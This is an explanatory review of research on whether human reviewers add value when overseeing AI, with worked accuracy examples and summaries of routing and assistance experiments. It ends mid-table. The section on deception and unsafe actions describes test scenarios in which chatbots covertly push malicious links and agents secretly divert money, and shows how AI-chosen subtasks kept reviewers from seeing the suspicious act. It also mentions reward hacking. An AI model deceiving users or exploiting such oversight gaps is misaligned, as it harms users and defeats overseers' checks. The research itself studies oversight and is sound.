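# What poor realized complementarity implies for human oversight of advanced AI

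## What is a human in the loop supposed to add, and how is it measured?

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. Examples include a doctor who confirms or rejects a software program's diagnosis, a judge who consults a computed risk score before deciding on bail, and an engineer who approves each command that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps) proposes to run.

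A human in the loop is supposed to notice when the AI is wrong and correct it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers and policymakers have often recommended a human reviewer as the "last line of defense" in fields such as lending, hiring and healthcare, and that this recommendation assumes the reviewer can catch and correct the AI's errors. A reviewer who approves everything adds only delay, and one who rejects good outputs along with bad ones can make decisions worse than the AI alone would have made them. A reviewer's value is therefore the number of errors they remove minus the number they introduce.

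### Where human judgement enters

People contribute judgement to AI safety by labelling training data, approving a system's outputs while it runs, and auditing the system or the company that built it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they preferred. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that raters working under time pressure make errors of judgement, which training then builds into the model. Approval applies to single outputs. For example, when an agent proposes to delete a folder, nothing happens until someone agrees. An auditor usually sees only a sample of a system's behaviour, along with the developer's own tests and records, so one overlooked fault may recur in thousands of outputs that nobody will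 examine. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) also note in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that a failure of oversight in training, evaluation or deployment makes downstream systems less reliable.

Strictly speaking, only the approver is a human in the loop. But raters, approvers and auditors all judge things that an AI could judge too, so what they add can be measured in the same way.

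### One hundred cases

Complementarity occurs when a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it formally as a team error smaller than both the human's error and the AI's. Both comparisons are essential because if a team beats the person but not the AI, the organisation would, on accuracy alone, do better to drop the reviewer.

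In an invented example, an AI system marks each of 100 changes to a company's software "safe" or "unsafe" to release. An engineer judges the same changes without seeing the AI's marks. The company later learns the right answers, and each change falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the AI was right and whether the engineer was right.

| | Engineer right | Engineer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
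| **AI right** | 50 (both right) | 20 (only the AI right) | 70 |
| **AI wrong** | 12 (only the engineer right) | 18 (neither right) | 30 |
| **Total** | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The AI is right 70 times and the engineer 62 times. A perfect chooser, who always picks the right answer if either of them gives it, would fail only on the 18 changes that both got wrong, and so would be right 82 times. The complementarity potential is how much more accurate the perfect chooser would be than the better of the two, here 82 − 70 = 12 percentage points.

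The general formula follows in two lines. The perfect chooser's score is the "both right" cell plus the two cells in which exactly one party is right. The better party's score is the "both right" cell plus the larger of those two cells. Subtract, and what remains is the smaller one:

potential = min(only the human right, only the AI right)

Shi and colleagues derive the same result, treating the AI's answer as the default. They call the "only the human right" cell the opportunity, because switching to the human's answer there corrects an error, and they call the "only the AI right" cell the risk.

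The potential depends on how much the AI's and the engineer's errors overlap, as well as on their accuracy. If the AI scores 70 and the engineer scores 62, the potential could be zero if the engineer also fails on every change the AI gets wrong. It could be 30 if they never fail on the same change. If their errors were statistically independent, both would fail on about 11.4 changes in 100 (0.30 × 0.38), and the potential would be 18.6. In the table, both fail on 18. Shi and colleagues call the difference between 18 and 11.4 the excess joint error, and these 6.6 points lower the potential from 18.6 to 12. Anything that makes people err where the AI errs therefore reduces what a reviewer could add, even if the reviewer's own score stays the same.

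### From potential to realized share

No real arrangement chooses perfectly, so it will gain less than the potential. Realized complementarity is the accuracy an actual arrangement adds beyond what the better of the two parties achieves alone, and the realized share is that figure divided by the potential. If the engineer sees the AI's marks, makes the final decisions and gets 73 right, realized complementarity is 3 points and the realized share is 3/12, or 25%. If the final score is 67, realized complementarity is −3 points and the share is −25%.

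That second result is easy to mistake for a success because 67 is well above the engineer's unaided 62. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) developed the distinction between potential and realized effect. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, they observe that studies reporting gains over unaided humans often leave out the comparison with the AI alone.

Their accounting uses a larger potential than the one defined here. In their worked example of 25 cases, the AI makes 13 errors and the human 15, and both are wrong on 5 cases. They count all 13 of the AI's errors as potential. Eight of these form the "inherent" part, which a perfect chooser could obtain. The other 5 form a "collaborative" part, which the pair could obtain only by working out an answer that neither had alone. A team that makes 9 errors has gained 4 cases, which is 31% of their total but 50% of the inherent part.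 The collaborative part is realistic for diagnosis or price estimates, where two people with different wrong answers may reach the correct one through discussion. It matters less for approvals. When the only choices are "safe" and "unsafe", two parties who are both wrong have given the same answer, and neither has much reason to reopen the case. The narrower potential is therefore the natural measure for oversight, although a team that does solve cases both parties initially got wrong can push the realized share above 100%.

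Even the narrower figure may be more than a reviewer can reach. The engineer and the AI disagree on 32 changes, and the AI is right on 20 of them. An engineer who cannot tell which 20 does best to follow the AI every time, which yields 70 right answers and no complementarity. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a benchmark that accounts for this, the score of an ideal reasoner who sees the case and both answers but not the truth. Here that benchmark lies between 70 and 82, depending on how well the visible evidence separates the 20 from the 12. A low realized share may therefore result from careless reviewers or from cases that gave them too little evidence to choose between the answers.

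Ferrario and colleagues raise further objections to complementarity as a standard. Computing it requires knowing the right answers, so it describes past cases and doesn't help the engineer with change number 101. It is relative, so two poor judges satisfy it if they do slightly better together than either does alone. It ignores the resources used, so three extra correct decisions count the same whether they took the engineer a minute or a month. It also counts all errors alike, though releasing a sabotaged change and delaying a harmless one are rarely equally bad. These objections are sound and limit what the measure can settle by itself. It is still useful, because if an arrangement has never shown complementarity on cases with known answers, there is little reason to expect it to catch errors on cases without them.

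### Why people and AI err on different cases

Hemmer and colleagues trace the potential to two sources: differences in information and differences in capability.

A radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical record, while an image classifier has only the scan. A car's assistance system can also have information the driver lacks, such as readings from laser sensors. To isolate the effect of such differences in information, Hemmer and colleagues had people estimate the prices of 15 houses with help from an AI model that knew each house's location, size and number of rooms. Some participants also saw a photograph, which the model never received. The photograph raised the inherent potential, measured in average pricing error, from about $43,000 to about $62,000.

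People and models can differ in capability even when they have the same information. People draw on a lifetime of experience of the physical and social world, whereas a model picks up regularities from its training data, including variations too small for people to notice. In a second experiment, the same team asked people to classify distorted photographs with one of two AI models. Both models had the same error rate on the 15 test images, but the team had trained one of them to do well on images that people find hard. The inherent potential was 6.4 percentage points with the ordinary model and 24.8 with the specially trained one. This shows that an AI can become a far better partner without becoming more accurate. However, the team picked the test images partly so that the two models' errors would differ, which makes the size of the increase weak evidence about everyday systems.

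Both sources are reasons to have a person oversee an AI, and not just a second AI. A human approver may know what the user really meant by an instruction. Xu and colleagues argue that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors. But neither advantage is guaranteed to last. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who consults an AI whose information partly overlaps with their own.

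The model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* allows complementarity only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. The range of AI ability between those two points narrows as the person's and the AI's information overlap more.

### Agreement and accuracy

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of pursuing the potential for complementarity. In routing, which the paper calls hybridization, the person and the AI answer separately, and a rule selects which answer to use in each case. In rater assistance, the person answers after seeing some form of AI help. Most human review resembles rater assistance, which raises the question of how much people should defer to the AI.

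In the example of the 100 software changes, the engineer could instead see the AI's marks before deciding. We assume this would change nothing on the 68 where the two would have agreed anyway. On each of the other 32, the engineer would either keep the answer they would have given alone or adopt the AI's.

| Disagreements where the engineer adopts the AI's answer | Agreement with the AI | Lowest possible accuracy | Expected accuracy if the engineer picks at random | Highest possible accuracy |
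|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 68% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 10 of 32 | 78% | 52% | 64.5% | 72% |
| 20 of 32 | 88% | 58% | 67% | 82% |
| 32 of 32 | 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Ten more agreements can raise accuracy by ten points or lower it by ten, depending on whether the engineer defers to the AI on changes where it is right or wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the reviewer may alter any answer. If an AI is right on seven of ten recommendations and the reviewer follows seven, final accuracy can be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

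Accuracy in the random column rises steadily as the engineer agrees with the AI more often, even though this engineer exercises no judgement. It never exceeds the AI's own 70%. An interface that merely leads people to defer to a better-than-human AI will therefore improve their scores in an experiment without helping anyone catch an error.

So reliance (how far people follow the AI) and decision quality (how often the final decision is right) need separate measures. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements on which the person goes with the AI. They then separate the loss caused by a wrong reliance level from the loss caused by following the AI on the wrong cases. Suppose the software changes contained enough evidence to sort all 32 disagreements correctly. The ideal engineer would follow the AI on 20 of them. An engineer who follows it on 20 random ones has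 the right reliance level but still falls 15 points short, entirely from picking the wrong cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make a similar point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies. Users who accept everything from an accurate system score well, but they are only complying.

### Knowing the answer and overriding the AI

Human accuracy on AI errors is easy to confuse with correct overrides. Human accuracy on AI errors is how often people answer correctly on the items the AI gets wrong, whether or not anyone uses their answers. In the example, it is 12 out of 30, or 40%. A correct override happens only when a reviewer replaces a wrong AI answer with a right one during an actual review process.

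The 40% comes from an engineer who had not seen the AI's marks. With the marks on the screen, the engineer might keep the right answer on only 5 of those 12 changes and accept the AI's wrong answer on the other 7. Those 7 are cases of overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output where the person would have done better unaided. Suppose the engineer also adopts the AI's right answer on 16 of the 20 changes where only the AI was right, and insists on a wrong one on the remaining 4. Those 4 are harmful overrides. The final score is 50 + 5 + 16 = 71. Because the AI was more accurate than the engineer alone, realized complementarity is correct overrides minus harmful ones, 5 − 4 = 1 point, and the realized share is about 8%.

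So an engineer who could have corrected 40% of the AI's errors (12 of 30) corrects 17% (5 of 30), and harmful overrides cancel most of that benefit. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) isolates where these corrections are lost by measuring relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which people who were right at first keep their answer against wrong advice. Here it is 5 of 12, or 42%. If people rarely know the answer when the AI is wrong, they need more expertise or better evidence. If they know it and then abandon it, the problem is how and when they see the AI's answer. Under routing they may never see the AI's answer, but their right answers can still be lost if the rule selects the AI's.

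AI help can also change what people know. A tool might make the engineer right on 10 more of the 70 changes the AI judged correctly, and wrong on 6 more of the 30 the AI misjudged. The engineer's score would rise from 62 to 66, but their accuracy on the AI's errors would drop from 40% to 20%, and the potential would fall from 12 points to 6. For this reason, Shi and colleagues measure accuracy separately on the AI's right and wrong answers. People corrected fewer of the AI's errors with both kinds of help the study tested.

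## How much of the possible gain do people and AI obtain on oversight tasks?

In experiments from the early 2020s, people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which tested people alone, AI alone and the combination. On average, the combination beat people alone but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so average realized complementarity was negative.

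Combinations of people and AI gained when people outperformed the AI and lost when the AI outperformed people. They also lost on tasks that required a decision, and did better on tasks that involved creating new content, such as a piece of writing. Neither finding is encouraging for oversight, since approving an output is a decision and the AI is often the stronger party. Jain and colleagues, drawing on the meta-analysis, add that complementarity is more likely when the AI completes parts of a task than when it completes all of it.

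The meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest. Shi and colleagues point out that most research on combining human and AI judgements used weak models and simplified prediction tasks, such as guessing a person's income or whether an offender will reoffend. Experiments with language models have since had mixed results, including one clear success.

### A success in inventory control

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants played a stock-ordering game. In each round, the player orders units of a product before knowing how many customers will want. Leftover stock costs money, unmet demand means lost sales, and deliveries may arrive late or not at all. Each participant played three games built on real sales data, with a different, randomly assigned arrangement for each. The scores below are profits on a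 common scale.

| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula, no person | 0.376 |
| Language model that sees the formula's advice, no person | 0.482 |
| Person who sees the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Person who sees the language model's advice and reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four rounds | 0.464 |

People with the language model's advice outperformed both the model alone and people who had only the formula. Their input helped most where the model misinterpreted the situation, for example by failing to detect that an order had been lost.

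An average like this can mislead because it can rise even if nobody beats both their own solo score and the AI's, for example if weak players copy the AI and strong players ignore it. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated how many people did beat both. If nobody did, the share of people scoring above any level the AI fails to reach could not be larger with its advice than without it. Any increase in that share is therefore a minimum for the share of people who beat both scores. That minimum was between 30% and 60% of participants, depending on the game.

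In the last row of the table, where people gave only occasional guidance and the model placed the orders, the pair did no better than the model alone. The collaboration worked when a person made every decision, saw the results a few rounds later and could adjust a number up or down. Someone who approves or rejects an AI's output usually has less room to adjust it and may never learn whether the decision was right.

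### What people could have added

The most direct evidence on oversight tasks comes from three linked studies. Rishub Jain, who worked on the first at Google DeepMind, took a leading part in all three, and each later study adapted methods from the earlier ones. They are therefore best read as one research programme rather than three independent replications.

Jain and colleagues studied fact-checking using 1,918 sentences from real answers that Google's chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time. Individual online raters, who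 could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among the raters of each sentence was right 80.6% of the time.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the approach works beyond fact-checking. They drew questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, puzzles, long documents, fact-finding and detecting deceptive AI behaviour. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 420 online raters supplied the unaided human answers. The team dropped one source from the routing tests because the AI scored 98.3% on it, and kept 952 of the remaining questions for testing.

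Shi and colleagues chose tasks closer to safety work. Raters judged whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether an agent's action log looked suspicious, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Other items tested facts, reasoning and bias. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 online raters, and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. The main AI models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

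Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both report the four cells needed to work out the complementarity potential.

| | Both right | Only the AI right | Only people right | Neither right | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 41.0% | 27.9% | 8.9% | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 15.5% | 12.7% | 22.0% | 78.0% |

In the first row, the AI alone scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%, and a perfect chooser would have added 8.9 points to the AI's score. In the second, the AI scored 65.3%, people scored 62.5%, and the potential gain was 12.7 points. These gains are sizeable, but they would have been about 15.5 and 21.7 points if people and AI erred independently. They are smaller because questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too.

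Still, people were a better complement to an AI than another AI was. Shi and colleagues measured how closely two judges' successes and failures coincide, on a scale where 1 means they always do. Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60 with each other, but each scored about 0.41 with the human raters. On the items kept for testing, always choosing the better of the two models' answers would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78% to 79% for always choosing the better of one model's answer and the human answer. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. This is one of the better empirical arguments for having a person, and not just a second model, check an AI's work.

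### What routing obtained

The simplest way to pursue the possible gain is routing. Jain and colleagues routed cases by the AI's confidence, measured as the share of its runs that agreed on the verdict. If 62% or fewer of the runs agreed, the human majority decided. Otherwise the AI's verdict stood.

The rule sent the 280 uncertain sentences, out of 1,918, to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and unaided raters on 71.3%, so using the raters' answers raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a later round, raters also saw search results and quotations the AI had gathered, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

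Jain and colleagues don't report what a perfect chooser would have scored, but the AI was wrong on 12.3% of the sentences, so the potential gain cannot have exceeded 12.3 points. The actual gain of 3.6 points was therefore at least 29% of the potential, by far the best result of the three studies.

Routing did far worse on the broader set of tasks. In the test by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI was wrong on 85 of the 952 items, but the routing rule sent only nine of those 85 to people. The best result was 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. This is a net gain of four right answers, so the rule must also have replaced about five right AI answers with wrong human ones. The realized share was therefore four of a possible 85, or 4.7%.

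The AI's confidence was a poor guide to where people could help. After adjustment to match actual accuracy, it averaged 0.77 on items that only the AI got right, 0.65 on items that only people got right, and 0.52 on items that both got wrong. Selecting questions by low confidence will therefore include many that people cannot answer either and miss those where the AI is confidently wrong. Even the best threshold chosen with hindsight would have reached only 69.5%.

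Shi and colleagues tried many more rules, combining four measures of the AI's confidence with several ways of adjusting them. They applied these combinations to each dataset with aided and unaided raters, for 260 configurations in all. Within each configuration they picked the rule that did best on the test items, which inflates the result. The average was still 0.3 points below the better of the two parties.

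That average hides some small gains because it compares the rule with the better party on each dataset separately. With all test items pooled, taking the more self-consistent answer, Sonnet's or that of unaided raters, scored 67.9%, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The same rule gained 4.6 points on questions that called for web searches and lost 5.2 on a small set of questions about bias, where Sonnet was right 84.5% of the time and people 37.9%. With a gap that large, almost any deferral to people lowers accuracy.

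| Arrangement | AI alone | People alone | Perfect chooser | Result | Realized complementarity | Realized share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, routing to unaided people | 87.7% | 80.6% | not reported | 89.3% | +1.6 points | at least 13% |
| Jain and colleagues, routing to people shown evidence | 87.7% | 80.6% | not reported | 91.3% | +3.6 points | at least 29% |
| Xu and colleagues, best routing rule | 68.9% | 49.9% | 77.8% | 69.3% | +0.4 points | 4.7% |
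| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet and unaided people | 67.0% | 64.6% | 79.1% | 67.9% | +0.9 points | about 7% |

More elaborate methods also failed to consistently beat the better party. One router learned from past results when to trust each party. Paired with Gemini, it learned to choose the AI every time and so missed all 418 available human corrections. Another used a language model to decide who should answer each question, guided by patterns from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues. It averaged 1.1 points below the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues also tried methods that read the internal activity of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, but none consistently beat the better party.

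One reason to expect routing to be hard is that it requires a signal of when the AI is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a reliable signal would make the human answer unnecessary, because one could just reverse the AI's answer whenever the signal showed an error. A router can use a weaker signal, but even that was unavailable on most of these tasks.

### What AI help did to people's answers

The alternative to routing is to show people some of the AI's work and let them decide. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, using separate groups of about 72 raters each. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The figure marked "about" is calculated from the other averages.

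| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The AI's full write-up helped raters most when the AI was right and harmed their accuracy most when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was not significantly different from that of unaided raters. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because an AI can find the right web page and still reach the wrong verdict. This was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy.

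Accuracy did not clearly change when raters saw search results without selected quotations, or when they saw a "debate" between two AI write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts. Raters may have ignored the debates, which contained twice as much text as any other form of help. Showing the AI's verdict and confidence without any reasoning also made raters less accurate when the AI was wrong.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus worth an hour's pay for good accuracy. On sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters were 67.1% accurate with the bonus and 61.4% without it. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were still much less accurate on those sentences than those who worked unaided.

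Xu and colleagues tested a different idea, top-2 assistance, in which raters saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. They hoped that a choice of answers would make people think. On 122 items where the AI had low confidence, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

About two-thirds of that improvement came on the items the AI got right, where raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the items the AI got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Raters accepted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They also tended to choose the first of the two suggestions even when the second was correct.

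Shi and colleagues extended the method to three candidate answers, shown in random order and without confidence scores so that raters would not know which one the AI preferred. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. Across the 3,957 items, this reduced the number of potential corrections from roughly 500 to 280. When the AI's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11% of raters who chose a listed answer picked the right one on the deception questions, and 16% did on the questions about users' preferences.

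Their other method divided each task into smaller questions. Gemini answered those it was sure of, and raters could edit its answers and fill in the rest. Human accuracy on Gemini's errors was 36.2% without this help and 21.8% with it. Raters often had little left to fill in. On the questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters were mostly reviewing an AI's work again.

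Overall scores alone would not have shown this. Human accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three candidates and 64.5% with the divided tasks. Although people scored slightly higher with the divided tasks, they became less useful as a check because their errors overlapped more with the AI's. The published percentages imply that the potential gain fell from 12.7 points to about 7 with Sonnet's help and from 13.2 to about 7 with Gemini's, so even a perfect chooser would have had little more than half as much to gain.

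Top-2 assistance did no measurable harm on AI errors, while the version with three candidates apparently did a lot, probably because the studies used different kinds of questions. Xu and colleagues tested help only on questions where the AI was unsure. Unaided raters were right on just 19.3% of the AI's errors on those questions, so they had few right answers to abandon. Shi and colleagues included questions where the AI was confident and people would often have known better.

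### What happened as raters gained practice

Jain and colleagues later ran another wave of experiments with raters from the same pool, many of whom had already checked facts in earlier rounds. Individual raters working unaided were now 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing still worked, reaching 90.3% accuracy with unaided raters.

However, assistance no longer helped the raters. Those who saw quotations did about as well as unaided raters, and routing to the quotation group reached 90.5%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, raters who saw the AI's full write-up and its confidence scored 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters.

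This also casts some doubt on the 91.3% result. It came from a round open to everyone who had taken part before, whereas the 89.3% came from the first round, so some of the difference may reflect practice rather than the quotations. The earlier comparison used separate groups, which makes it better evidence that quotations help, at least with inexperienced raters.

An organisation that tests a form of AI help on new reviewers can't assume the benefit will last. It may need to repeat the test as its reviewers improve and include a group that gets no help.

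### Deception and unsafe actions

The most important cases for oversight are those in which an AI system misleads its user or does something harmful, and Xu and colleagues included three sets of them. In Hidden Agenda, a chatbot posing as a tutor tries to get the user to click a suspicious link, run some code or find a researcher's email address. In Web of Lies, a chatbot may defend a false answer. In SHADE-Arena, an agent carries out an office task and may secretly complete a harmful one too. Raters read each transcript and said whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious.

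These sets made up 19% of the test items but contained 28 of the 85 items that only people got right. Always choosing correctly between the human and AI answers would have added 21.9 points to the AI's score on SHADE-Arena and 11.7 on each of the others. The best routing rule added nothing on any of them. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring the AI's confidence, and on these tasks none separated right answers from wrong ones appreciably better than chance.

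The "potential" on SHADE-Arena, however, is almost exactly what coin-flipping would produce. The AI was wrong on 42.2% of these transcripts, and someone guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would be right on half of those, which gives about 21 points. Human raters were right on only 42.2% of the transcripts overall, which is worse than guessing. They may have noticed real warning signs in some cases and been misled in others. Xu and colleagues do find that people caught behaviour that resembled everyday fraud while the AI caught sabotage within routine operations. But the numbers alone are no reason to think that people had an ability a better router could exploit.

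The labels are also imperfect. A SHADE-Arena transcript counted as deceptive only if the agent succeeded at its harmful side task. An agent that tried and failed would count as innocent, so a rater who called it suspicious would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who also used SHADE-Arena, found one transcript that seemed to be mislabeled in this way.

Hidden Agenda offers better evidence that people contribute something distinct. People scored 83.3% and the AI 81.7%, and their errors hardly overlapped. The cases only people got right involved social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards someone's email address, while those only the AI got right involved technical threats, such as disguised links. The set had just 60 test items.

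Dividing the work between a person and an AI produced no correct answers on the 17 low-confidence deception items. In this method, which Xu and colleagues call subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine parts on average, sent the parts it was unsure of to a person and combined the answers. The method helped with questions that consist of separate look-ups, reaching 55% accuracy on 20 low-confidence fact-finding questions, against 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI.

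When an AI decides which questions reach the reviewer, the most important one may be left out. In one Hidden Agenda transcript, the chatbot gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In a SHADE-Arena case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all 14 itself, and nobody was asked whether the agent was behaving suspiciously.

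Shi and colleagues found clearer human strengths on their safety tasks. In one group of household-robot instructions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Part of this difference is caution, since people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, but they still corrected more errors than they would have introduced. On reports by an AI trading agent, Sonnet wrongly flagged as deceptive 31 honest messages that people judged correctly, and people made the reverse mistake on two.

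Routing lost much of the possible gain. Three of the routers all missed the same 59% or so of available human corrections on the robot, deception and SHADE-Arena tasks, compared with only 3% or 4% on the other five datasets. One cause was that the AI could be consistently wrong. In 39 cases on unsafe robot tasks, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on consistency kept Sonnet's answer.

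AI help did not solve the problem either. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people gave the right answer 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with the three candidate answers and 84.9% with the divided tasks. Help made them more accurate on safe plans, but that doesn't make up for the loss on unsafe ones when a reviewer's job is to stop dangerous actions.

### How much weight the figures can bear

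All three studies used online raters rather than specialists. Xu and colleagues recruited raters who had experience evaluating AI, but they were still lay people answering graduate-level science questions. Professional reviewers may know more about the cases they judge and may behave differently when they disagree with an AI.

The routing result from Xu and colleagues is statistically weak. They planned for an effect about as large as the one Jain and colleagues found, but the observed effect was much smaller. By their own estimate, the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, so it could not distinguish a small gain from none. The finding that routing reached only nine of the 85 useful cases is more informative, because it describes what the rule did and doesn't depend on a significance test. The results for particular kinds of task are less reliable, since some rest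 on fewer than ten items.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported their results. This probably overstates the gains they would get on new sentences, but likely not by much, because a range of thresholds produced gains and the 62% threshold still worked in the later wave.

Shi and colleagues' comparisons of aided and unaided raters can't establish that the help caused the differences, because the groups came from separate studies and raters may not have been randomly assigned to get help. Some groups were also tiny. Only 11 people made all the unaided judgements on the robot tasks, so a few unusually careful raters could account for much of the difference there. Each form of help also came from a different model, so the effects of the method and the model can't be separated. The AI helpers could not search the web, whereas the models used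 for comparison could on the factual and cultural questions. This probably explains part of the 26-point drop in human accuracy on the fact-finding questions when raters saw three candidate answers.

Even so, the drop in human accuracy on AI errors is probably real. The drop appeared with both models, and Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with concurrent groups. Its size, from about 37% to about 21%, is less certain.

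The potential depends on which tasks are chosen. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect AI leaves people little to add. They rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code, on which the model scored 95.8%, and another on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), on which it scored 96%. The potential on those tasks was at most about four points. The 12.7-point potential therefore applies to tasks that are difficult for AI, and would overstate what people could add to AI oversight in general.

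### Stronger models

None of the models in these studies is among the strongest now available. Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash were the smaller, cheaper models in their families. How better models would change the results depends on which errors remain.

Some of the change is arithmetic, because the potential can never be larger than the AI's error rate and so must eventually shrink as the AI improves on a given task. There is also some reason to doubt that people will keep correcting the same fraction of the remaining errors. In all three studies, people were less accurate on the items the AI got wrong than on those it got right. In the data from Shi and colleagues, unaided people were right on about 76% of the items Sonnet got right and 37% of those it got wrong. If better models first eliminate the errors that people find easy to spot, human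 accuracy on the errors that remain will fall.

AI may not become reliable on simple questions before harder ones. In the study by Xu and colleagues, each of the 12 fact-finding questions that only people got right could be answered with a single search, while the AI did well on questions that required several steps. Jain and colleagues likewise expect AI ability to remain uneven, with unexpected failures on particular problems even where the AI is better overall. People could still contribute on those problems, provided that someone could tell which ones they were.

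The harm from showing people an AI's verdict seems more likely to carry over to stronger models than the benefit of showing only evidence. The harm has appeared with several models and on many kinds of task. A stronger model will be right more often, so people will be right to defer to it more often, and its mistakes may be harder to recognise. The benefit was found on a single task and had disappeared by the time the raters were experienced.

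There is no direct evidence on complementarity between people and AI systems that surpass human experts. Shi and colleagues say their experiments do not establish how complementarity would behave with such systems. It would also be harder to measure, because every figure above depends on someone knowing the right answers. Jain and colleagues note that reliable labels are already hard to obtain in some areas, such as moral reasoning, and expect this to become harder as AI judgements become indistinguishable from those of experts.

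## Do professionals override AI at the right moments?

Recent experiments with analysts, teachers and doctors give only limited support to the idea that professionals would do better than the online raters. The idea is plausible because a doctor or a data analyst knows more about the cases, has seen more of the ways they go wrong, and has a reputation at stake. If inexperience caused most of the raters' failures, professionals should keep their own judgement when the AI is wrong and defer when it is right.

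### Analysts working with an agent that took sides

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial of how far experts defer to an AI agent. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (statistical methods for working out what caused an outcome) to analyse a dataset with a coding agent. All had passed a knowledge test, and 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026). Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to the German news site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

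The task concerned a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. Participating analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to all farms or close it. The cooperative's board wanted a rise of about 3% to 4% but did not say how to measure productivity. The analysts therefore had to make several choices that the data could not settle, which Turner (2026) describes in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

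| Decision | One defensible option | The other defensible option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
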